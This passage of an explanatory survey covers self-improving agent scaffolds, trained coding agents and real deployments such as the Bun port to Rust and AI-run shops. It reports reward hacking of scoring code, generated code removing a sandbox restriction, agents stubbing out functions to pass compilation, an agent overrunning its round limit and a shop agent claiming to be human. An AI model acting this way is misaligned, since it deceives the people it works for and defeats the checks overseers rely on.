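where $s$ is a task's starting program and $u$ scores the improved one. STOP then gives the improver its own code as the program to improve, with $\hat{u}$ as the score, and repeats this with each new version.

The main task was to find a hidden rule. Each example was a string of ten bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in certain secret positions was odd, and a few labels were wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on unseen examples rose over the first one to three rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%. It also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more gradually.

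GPT-3.5 had started ahead, scoring 65% with the seed improver against 61% for GPT-4, which tended to write complicated programs that ran out of time. A good initial score therefore didn't mean that a model could improve its scaffold. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. A damaged improver then wrote its own replacement, so errors could build up over successive rounds.

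GPT-4's improvers used methods such as keeping the best few attempts and extending each one, or combining parts of different attempts. Researchers published similar scaffolds only after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so the model wasn't copying them, although the underlying search methods are much older. An improver developed on the hidden-rule task also beat the seed improver on five other tasks. It scored 75.1% against the seed's 21.2% on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only 22.1% against 20.6% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. All these tasks were small puzzles that software could score quickly. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those of human experts.

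### A strong designer and a weaker worker

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 for the design work and GPT-3.5 for the tasks, to save money. In each round, GPT-4 described an idea for a new agent, wrote the code, reviewed it twice for novelty and tried up to five times to fix any errors. It had access to all the earlier agents and their scores. The table compares the best agent GPT-4 found for each test with the best of several hand-built ones.

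| Test, with GPT-3.5 as the worker | Best hand-built agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| Questions on many subjects | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6% | 34.6% |
| Small ARC puzzles | 8.0% | 13.7% |

The margins of error overlap in the last three rows. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had enough knowledge for the reading and mathematics questions but made mistakes that a good scaffold could catch, while it often lacked the knowledge needed for the science questions. Rearranging calls to the same model cannot supply a missing fact, although a search tool might.

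The three best agents found with mathematics questions all did better than the hand-built ones on reading comprehension. Only one of the three did better on the questions covering many subjects, and its lead of 67.0% to 65.9% was well within the margin of error. Results were mixed when Hu and colleagues moved three of the ARC agents to other models. One scored 37.0% with GPT-4, compared with 23.0% for the best hand-built agent. But the agent that worked best with GPT-3.5 scored 38.7% with Claude Sonnet, slightly below the 39.3% of a simple hand-built agent. GPT-3.5 seemed to need an elaborate feedback system, while the stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision.

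The choice of model mattered more than any agent design the search found. Claude Sonnet scored at least 24.7% in every hand-built agent, while GPT-3.5 reached only 13.7% in the best agent GPT-4 designed for it. The questions required no actions in the outside world, so the results don't show whether the same search would help with long tasks. A run of 25 or 30 agents is also too short to establish where the gains would level off.

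### An archive of imperfect agents

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with an archive containing one programming agent, which can run commands and view or replace whole files. In each round, it picks a parent agent from the archive, and OpenAI's o1 model reads a record of one of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

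The probability of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves only 20% but has no offspring gets almost the same weight, 0.047. This keeps weaker agents in play because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. In the SWE-bench run, the line of descent that led to the best agent twice fell below its parent's score.

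The table shows the results on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

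The best SWE-bench agent could view selected lines and replace short passages instead of whole files. It tried again if it had produced no changes or had only edited tests, and it could make several attempts and have a model choose among them. These changes are sensible but mostly fix weaknesses in the deliberately basic starting agent. On the same 200 tasks, the hand-built OpenHands agent scored 51.0% with the same model. Zhang and colleagues also report that better agents generally cost more to run, so some of the gain came from using more computation on each task.

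The search can select agents that scored well partly by luck, as the Polyglot results show. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent on the full benchmark, its score fell to 30.7%, from 38.0% on the 50 tasks that had guided the search. The starting agent's score barely changed, at 14.2%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Repeated runs of the search gave similar results, but those scores came from the same 50 tasks.

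The new scaffolds helped other models much more on SWE-bench than on Polyglot. The scaffold found on SWE-bench raised o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold, so that scaffold was limiting both models. The scaffold found on Polyglot, with o3-mini as the worker, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3%. Even in the original scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than o3-mini did after 80 rounds of rewriting.

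The scaffold developed on SWE-bench raised o3-mini's Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. When the starting agent wrote every change, progress slowed after the early rounds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run of the full system would keep improving.

### Reading the full record of earlier attempts

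Meta-Harness gives the designer far more information than the earlier systems did. It stores the code, scores and complete run records of every previous scaffold as files. A single evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of these files. The designer can't fit them all into its context window, so it searches them with command-line tools. In the most demanding experiment, it typically read 82 files per round.

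With this access, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the text-classification tasks used in the search, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, as the worker. When the designer could see only code and scores, the best scaffold scored 41.3%. Adding summaries written by a model lowered that to 38.7%, perhaps because the summaries left out details needed to find the cause of a failure.

On separate test questions, the chosen scaffold scored an average of 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and added less than a quarter as much text to the context. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges in legal cases. On a chemistry dataset, the new scaffold scored 14.0%, two points below the hand-designed one. On nine datasets not used in the search, it led by an average of 2.9 points.

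Lee and colleagues also searched for a better way to retrieve solved examples for olympiad-level mathematics. The resulting scaffold raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. But a standard keyword search over the same collection alone raised scores by 3.4 points.

The gains were smallest where people had already done a lot of work. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, the search started from two strong hand-built scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scaffold it found scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the better of the two, a difference of one or two tasks. Another team's scaffold reportedly scored 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that from its public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the search reached 37.6%, against 35.5% for the best hand-built alternative. Lee and colleagues used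 the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, so these small leads may be partly luck. Even with its best scaffold, Haiku scored more than 20 points below the lowest Opus score they list, 58.0%.

*HERO* (2026) describes a later version that uses GPT-5 as the designer and returns to the starting scaffold if no rewrite scores higher on the search tasks. This rule prevents the chosen scaffold from scoring lower than the starting one on those tasks, but it could still do worse on new tasks.

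According to Lee and colleagues, this way of working became practical only around early 2026, after major improvements in programming agents. The search for better scaffolds therefore depends partly on progress in models, because stronger models are also better at designing scaffolds.

### Higher scores without better work

A search keeps whatever scores well, including programs that exploit a mistake in the scoring. In an early version of STOP, one program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, which caused the scoring code to report an accuracy of over 1000%. Zelikman and colleagues also found that programs sometimes ignored limits on the number of model calls. Where the limits were not strictly enforced, these programs did better, so the search favoured them.

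Some rewrites removed a safety restriction on how the generated code ran. In 10,000 attempts, a simple text check flagged this in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's, and an explicit warning did not lower the rate. Comments in the code described the change as a way to improve efficiency, and there is no need to assume any intention to escape. But the risk grows with the number of rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent 0.42% chance of removing the restriction, a run of 80 rewrites would have about a 29% chance of removing it at least once.

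The model that proposed improvements to the Darwin Gödel Machine could see SWE-bench's hidden tests, so the system had an obvious way to cheat. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of memorised answers, and the SWE-bench scaffold also improved performance on Polyglot, which supports this finding. Lee and colleagues similarly searched their scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks. Such checks are easier with code than with a model's weights, which people can't read directly. They are less useful when the scoring is flawed. *AutoDesign* (2026) applies scaffold search to design work, where an evaluator has to judge quality, so the search can exploit anything the evaluator wrongly rewards.

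### Whether better agents become better designers

The argument for runaway improvement is that a better scaffold produces a better designer, which writes a still better scaffold, and so on. Suppose the first rewrite adds a gain $g$, and each later one adds $k$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rewrites, the total gain is

$$g(1 + k + k^2 + \cdots + k^{n-1}).$$

If $k$ stays below 1, the total never exceeds $g/(1-k)$. For example, with $g = 10$ and $k = 0.5$, all future rewrites can add no more than 20 in total. If $k$ stays above 1, each gain is larger than the last, at least until something else limits the process. A better designer raises $k$, but $k$ falls as the easy faults disappear. Runaway improvement therefore requires each new scaffold to be better at designing scaffolds, not just at benchmarks, by enough to make up for the growing difficulty.

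STOP came close to testing this argument, since its score measures how well a program improves other programs. But Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at the tasks without getting better at improving itself. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues could test the argument, because the designer never changed in their experiments.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that agents can get better at improving themselves. When the evolving agents wrote the changes, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote them all. The final SWE-bench score was also higher, at 50.0% compared with 39.0%. However, although both versions ran for the same number of rounds, the first cost about $22,000 and the second about $10,000. The comparison also covers only programming, where writing a better scaffold and doing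 the benchmark tasks require much the same skill.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could become better designers outside programming. They combined the designer and the worker in one program and let it rewrite both. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and another was to write the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks from five runs of each version.

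| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed designer | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Letting the designer change clearly helped, although the full system's lead over the version people had adapted was not statistically significant. Part of the paper-review gain came from fixing the format of the answers, because the starting agent had scored zero for not using the required one. On Polyglot, where the original system already worked, hyperagents improved only about as much as that system had.

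A further experiment tested skill at designing agents separately from skill at the tasks. Zhang and colleagues took agents from the first two tasks and had them design agents for a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each designer fixed for 50 rounds and measured the improvement in the best agent it produced. The median improvement was zero for both the starting designer and designers from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine. Designers from the hyperagent runs produced a large improvement, and nearly all the benefit came from the transferred designer, not the transferred worker. These designers had acquired general methods, such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance.

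This is the best evidence so far that a system can become better at improving scaffolds, and that the skill can carry over to a different kind of task. But the starting designer was very easy to beat, since its agents again failed to give answers in the required format. Learning to record results and notice such a failure could produce a big improvement once and a much smaller one the next time. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In terms of the formula, the results show that a designer can improve, but not that $k$ stays above 1 over many rounds.

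A system could also choose parent agents by how well their descendants perform, instead of by their own scores. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. This is closer to what the runaway argument requires, though measuring productivity doesn't by itself increase it.

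### Changing the weights instead

Even a designer that kept improving would have to work with the same underlying model. For this reason, Zelikman and colleagues say STOP falls short of full recursive self-improvement. Training can help the model recognise bad plans more often, or store knowledge that would otherwise have to be in the prompt. "Darwin Gödel Machine" suggests that a future version of its system could rewrite its own training code, but leaves this out because training is expensive.

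A scaffold search can test and discard a change within hours, and a person can read what changed. Training a leading model takes far more computation, and the result is harder to inspect. If agents help a company's researchers train a stronger model, that model may then design better scaffolds, but the improvement no longer comes from the loop alone.

Some systems already change both the model's weights and its scaffold. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model while it edits its own scaffold, without a stronger outside model as the designer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well as Meta-Harness on a text-classification task for which Meta-Harness had used a 120-billion-parameter worker and Claude Opus 4.6 as the designer. Training a small model can therefore replace some of what a scaffold search gets from much larger models, at least on a narrow task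 with clear scores.

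## Agents in real use in 2025 and 2026, and what changed inside the model

The companies behind the leading models took the more expensive approach of changing the weights. The loop in a 2026 coding agent is much like Auto-GPT's, but developers have trained its model to work in such loops. Guo and colleagues call this change internalization, meaning that planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors increasingly come from the model's weights, without a scaffold having to prompt for them. Context windows have also grown far beyond GPT-4's 8,000 tokens, and models have become better at writing prompts.

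### Training on whole runs

Ordinary text contains many finished programs but few complete records of someone trying a fix, reading the error and trying again. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at this. The model attempts a task many times, often with tools, and an external check scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text from the better attempts.

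Suppose that in one attempt the model writes texts $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ after reading contexts $c_1, \ldots, c_T$, and the attempt earns a score $R$. If attempts at the same task score $b$ on average, the simplest method moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability the model gives to text $a_t$ in context $c_t$. After an above-average attempt, this raises the probability of what the model wrote along the way, including its plans and tool calls.

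Suppose a model tries ten times to repair a program. In four attempts it runs the program's tests before finishing, and three of those succeed. In the other six it skips the tests, and one succeeds. The average score is 0.4, so the attempts with tests average 0.35 above it and the others 0.23 below. Training on these scores will make the model run tests more often, even without a prompt instructing it to. Auto-GPT's prompt included an instruction to criticise past decisions, but an instruction can't favour criticism that improves the result over criticism that only sounds careful.

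*OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher* reports that OpenAI trains models on tasks that require them to manage large contexts and split work into subtasks, which BabyAGI's scaffold was designed to organise from outside the model. Companies publish few details of such training, so outsiders can't separate its effect from that of larger models or better data. METR found that further training improved GPT-4 agents about as much as the step up from GPT-3.5 Turbo did, which suggests that the effect is large. The effect should also vary between tasks, since reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and software can score a program far more easily than a business plan.

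### Longer contexts and better prompts

The largest context windows now hold about a million tokens, so an agent can often keep the full record of hours of work. Auto-GPT had to search a database for fragments of its record. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that mini-SWE-agent lets its list of messages grow and relies on the model's window to hold it.

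Long jobs can eventually fill even a longer context window, so the standard loop in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises old steps once the context reaches 80% of its budget.

Willison (2025) had doubted that models could write better prompts than a moderately experienced person, because their training data contained few good examples. By September 2025 he found the leading models competent at writing prompts for themselves and each other. He thought newer training data was one reason and suspected that companies had also trained models to do this deliberately, but he called this a hunch from anecdotal evidence. The skill matters a lot for subagents because they have only the text another model call gives them. In METR's 2023 tests, a GPT-4 agent ruined a run by leaving a student's university out of its request to a subagent.

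### Loops of a few lines

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) shows the complete loop of a research prototype, which is 18 lines of code. Willison's 2023 program was not much longer.

The software around the loop has become more elaborate. According to *Harness Engineering*, Claude Code lets searches and file reads run at the same time because that is safe, but not edits or commands. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares coding agents by their loops and also by their tools, their stored history, how they find relevant files and how they isolate the code they run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the interesting decisions are about how a scaffold defines the goal, tests for success, shortens the context and detects a lack of progress. BabyAGI's weather report never ended because the program had no test for success and no way to detect that it was stuck.

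Agents with trained habits still need hard limits. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two similar loops in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. One scaffold enforced its limits in software, while the other, using Claude Code, stated them only in the prompt. In the second, an agent with a limit of 30 rounds ran for 67. The comparison covers only eight runs of one loop and three of the other, but a limit enforced in software doesn't depend on the model following it.

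Self-prompting is now an ordinary product feature. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a `/loop` command that sends the agent a prompt on a repeating schedule. If the user types nothing after the command, Claude Code runs a default prompt for autonomous maintenance.

### Whether these are still existing parts

Connecting a 2026 model to an 18-line loop is literally assembling existing parts. The weights stay fixed, and anyone can write the loop. Dan and colleagues' results with mini-swe-agent show that the combination can do work that Auto-GPT could not.

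The hope of 2023, however, was the stronger one that GPT-4 already had the necessary abilities and only needed a loop to bring them out. The success of a model trained on many runs inside a loop doesn't show that GPT-4 had those abilities, because the later model was trained specifically to work that way. Supporters of the early programs can fairly reply that those programs had the right structure, since developers need some loop with tools to generate the training runs. Guo and colleagues expect the scaffold to remain, but leave open how much of an agent's behaviour developers will put in the model and how much in the software. Developers therefore use the loop both to train the model and to run it afterwards.

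### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the work took 11 days. At ten tokens a line, the code would come to more than five million tokens, too many to fit in even a million-token context window.

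Sumner divided the work among about 50 loops, called dynamic workflows in Claude Code. At the peak, 64 runs of the model worked at once. He described the loops in ordinary language and Claude wrote and edited them, so the model produced part of its own scaffold under his direction. Each main stage had a different source of feedback.

| Stage | Work list | What exposed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the code | 1,448 Zig files | Two reviewing subagents for each piece of work |
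| Make it compile | About 16,000 errors | The Rust compiler |
| Make it start | Bun's main commands | Crash reports |
| Restore its behaviour | Test files, about 100 at a time | Failed tests |
| Make it work on six platforms | Remaining failures on each platform | The complete test suite |

The reviewers saw only the changes, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found that new code, which compiled and looked plausible, freed memory that another library was still using and would later free again. The separate context kept the author's arguments away from the reviewer, but both calls used the same model and could still miss the same errors.

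The test suite was a much stronger check. On Linux it made about 1.39 million assertions, each comparing a result with the expected one. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions of Bun. Within two days of the first full automated run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests had really run and merged the new code.

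One engineer, Sumner, supervised the project, and he did far more than state a goal. Before any translation began, he and Claude spent about three hours working out how Zig patterns should look in Rust. Claude put the results into a guide for the other runs, and Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For most of the 11 days, he watched the output and had Claude correct the loops.

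Some of those corrections were essential. Two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing a folder began using commands that hid or discarded each other's work, so Sumner had Claude forbid those commands. Later, when agents were told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do the functions' work. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

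The port passed its tests but still broke some things that had worked before. Sumner lists 19 known regressions of this kind. In one, a line of Zig checked a condition and added a file to a list. The Rust line that replaced it looked equivalent, but it is left out of released versions, so the file was added only in development versions. The team has fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

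The model calls would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025. The port is in use: Sumner says Claude Code has switched to it, and Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which had a Bun version number newer than the latest public release.

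### A vending machine, a shop and a café

Nakajima's original idea for BabyAGI was to have it run a business, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tested that idea with real money. Its experiments grew from one vending machine into stores and cafés within about a year (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the agent running the first machine initially lost money, gave staff steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a similar agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026).

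In 2026 Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the goods, prices and decoration, found painters online, and interviewed and hired two employees. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people signed the lease, helped with permits and stepped in when needed. Andon Labs formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay. Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, then persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute.

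The shop could operate, but its early results were poor. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, reports a loss of about $13,000 and Luna's estimate that the shop needed sales of $500 a day to break even. Rent alone was $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reports that total revenue was only $2,000 at the time of writing. In it, Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says that Luna "can do all of those tasks individually" but that making a profit might need something more strategic. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate account that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

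Running a shop is a demanding test, since many human owners lose money too, and Andon Labs did not expect a profit. Without a human manager in the same location for comparison, nobody can say how much of the loss was the agent's fault. The agent's mistakes are more informative than the loss. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in the same way, and Willison (2026) relays that the agent there ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, but they thought the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Each order was easy to place, and nothing in the ordering process checked whether it made sense.

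### The hobbyists' successors

The closest successor to Auto-GPT is OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a person's files and messaging apps. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, built the prototype in about an hour as a link between WhatsApp and Claude, according to Turing Post. OpenClaw passed 100,000 stars on GitHub in its first week in late January 2026, compared with Auto-GPT's 44,000 in seven days. An online guide titled *OpenClaw* gives a total of 373,000 stars by May.

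OpenClaw runs as a single process and works with models from several companies. Its *heartbeat* sends the agent a prompt at set intervals, so it can start work without a new message from the user (theaibridges, *OpenClaw*). The program keeps its memory in ordinary text files. *Four Things OpenClaw Got Right* (deadneurons) argues that people like this because they can read and correct what the agent has stored. Subagents don't receive the user's profile or memories, which protects private information, but the main agent must then include every relevant detail in its request.

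The agent can also write new *skills*, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that if a user describes a task that no existing skill covers, the agent will draft a new one. This addresses Xiao's complaint that Auto-GPT could not reuse its work.

The best-known success is modest but useful. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes how developer AJ Stuyvenberg's agent emailed car dealers over several days and negotiated $4,200 off the price. The dealer's offer confirmed the result, and a buyer could reject a bad offer. But this is a single published story, and it doesn't show what Stuyvenberg could have negotiated himself or how many other users' agents failed.

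### Good engineering and rejected research

OpenClaw was also the scaffold in a careful test of open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' own authors, who had spent months on the questions, reviewed the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike the data it was meant for.

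Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, access to graphics processors for experiments, and the open web. The reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments badly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow, but they considered the agents' initial ideas reasonable and found a few minor results interesting.

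The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled finished papers. People fixed one fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, which was a typical failure in 2023, but this didn't happen.

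The agents failed at deciding what to do when an idea didn't work. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, then wrote a paper arguing that no useful signal existed. The human reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap", and the agent made nearly the same criticism in its own final review.

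Over fifteen rounds of revision, the two agents' own reviews never recommended accepting their papers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither went back to look for a new approach. They could have started subagents with fresh contexts to do so, and each had more than half of its budget for model calls left at the end. This weakens the idea that a loop only needs a good critic, since a critic can correctly reject a paper without suggesting a better experiment.

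A poor scaffold might have been responsible, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset, which was better than the artificial ones, but it again ran inadequate experiments and produced nothing substantially new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. In earlier trial runs with Claude Opus 4.8, switching off its long reasoning had made the literature review and writing worse. Rewriting the scaffold helped less. When the researchers had Claude Fable 5 improve it using records of those trials, the model made sweeping changes based on single examples.

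Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The task required a paper, which may have encouraged the agents to present failure as a negative result. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited, and GPT-6 Astra is newer still. Even so, it is hard to dismiss the contrast between the agents' days of competent technical work and the weak decisions it supported, because both occurred in the same runs.

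### Interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides evidence from many more tasks, although the company is describing its own product. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

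The figure doesn't measure how much help people gave. Correcting one file name would count the same as repeatedly fixing the agent's bad plans, and some people may have intervened because they changed their minds about what they wanted. OpenAI says that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. It used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and left out those with uncertain outcomes, so the figure may exclude many open-ended tasks. An average over six months may also understate what the latest model can do alone.

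People still chose most of the direction. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. This is weak evidence by itself, because an important decision can take one sentence while the resulting code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says its staff set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### What the successful runs share

Sumner's agents had an existing program to copy, a precise goal and tests that caught errors quickly. Most of their work was execution in Meyerson and colleagues' sense, because the original code already contained the solution. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to supply the insight themselves. Agents can succeed without a program to copy, though. In an earlier experiment that Kirgis and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6, also running in OpenClaw, built and released an iPhone app. But an app is easier to judge than a research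 idea, because a developer can open it and see whether it works.

The presence of an external check can't explain the difference alone, because checks vary in how precisely they locate a mistake and how soon they show whether a fix worked. A failed software test usually points to a particular function, and an agent can try another fix within minutes. A shop's bank balance reliably shows a loss, but not whether the prices, the location or the products caused it, and a better decision may take weeks to affect sales. The feedback on the research papers fell between these, since it identified specific problems but left the agent to work out how to fix them.

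Tasks with quick, precise checks are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, so coding agents benefit from tests both during training and while they work. This makes it risky to extrapolate from a million lines of translated code to research or management. The gap might close if AI reviewers can reliably judge research, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, developers could then use the reviewers' scores for training. Their two papers can't establish that AI reviewers are reliable, because both deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

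### Notes in place of learning

Current agents make up for their fixed weights by saving notes. Claude Code's automatic memory files stay on the user's computer until someone edits or deletes them. In the scientific software project, a later run saved tool calls by using an earlier run's notes on which folder to skip and which habits of the older programming language to avoid.

Notes work well for facts and rules that fit in a few sentences. Sumner's ban on long excuses for workarounds changed the agents' behaviour within hours, but a person had worked out that lesson. Agents have more trouble finding the right lesson themselves. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write down what they had learned from playing a complex board game. None improved, even after 30 trials. The models may have drawn the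 wrong lessons, or failed to apply good ones. However, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with its earlier reasoning preserved, which shows that stored text can support rapid learning in some games.

Some skills may be impossible to teach through notes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written advice to the next, who has never played. The comparison understates how well notes work for programming, where the model already has most of the skill and mainly lacks facts about a particular project. It is more persuasive for managing a shop, where much of what an experienced owner knows about customers would be hard to write down.

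Luna's own account shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent has learned. In *On Running a Real Business*, written after 13 days, Luna describes growing revenue and new relationships with local artists, and claims to be "learning by doing". A language model can write this whether or not its decisions have improved. Better evidence would be Luna repeating fewer mistakes over several months than an identical agent whose notes the researchers had erased.

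Developers can also use records of past runs to train the next model, which is part of what Guo and colleagues call co-evolution. This could give the model skills that written notes would not convey. But developers would do the training, and only after the work was over, so an agent in the middle of a job would still depend on its context and files.

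## What observers predicted, and what self-prompting agents mean for catastrophic risk

Forecasts made when the first self-prompting programs appeared are modest evidence, because people who understood the loop and the model should have predicted later events better than people who didn't. A useful set dates from April 2023, when Seth Herd, who works on AI safety, posted ten arguments about these programs on the LessWrong forum and other users disputed them. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), Herd suggested that programs like Auto-GPT might "fan the sparks of AGI in GPT-4 into a fire". AGI is artificial general intelligence, and alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

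### Herd's argument for the loop

Herd thought human intelligence depends on splitting problems into parts and reflecting on one's own thinking, and that a loop would give a model these abilities, along with memory for the task. He admitted the existing programs were limited and error-prone. But BabyAGI had taken about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing the code, so he thought improvements might also come easily. In a longer post that month, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, he added that individuals and small businesses would be able to contribute.

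An easy start is weak evidence that progress will be easy. Unlike a demonstration, which only has to work once, a useful agent has to get through many steps on most attempts, and even small error rates at each step make that much harder. One commenter on Herd's first post, who had spent several days using BabyAGI and Auto-GPT, was surprised that they went off track even when writing blog posts from a list.

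### The argument that a minimal loop should be enough

Another commenter expected a capable model to succeed in almost any loop. Even with poor prompts, a general intelligence in GPT-4's position would work out how to use the loop to write down ideas and return to them. GPT-4 had not done so, and the commenter concluded that the missing ability had to come from the model itself, not from changes to the loop. In this view, Auto-GPT's failure counted against the whole approach, and if larger models of the same design kept failing in the same way, that would suggest the design was safe.

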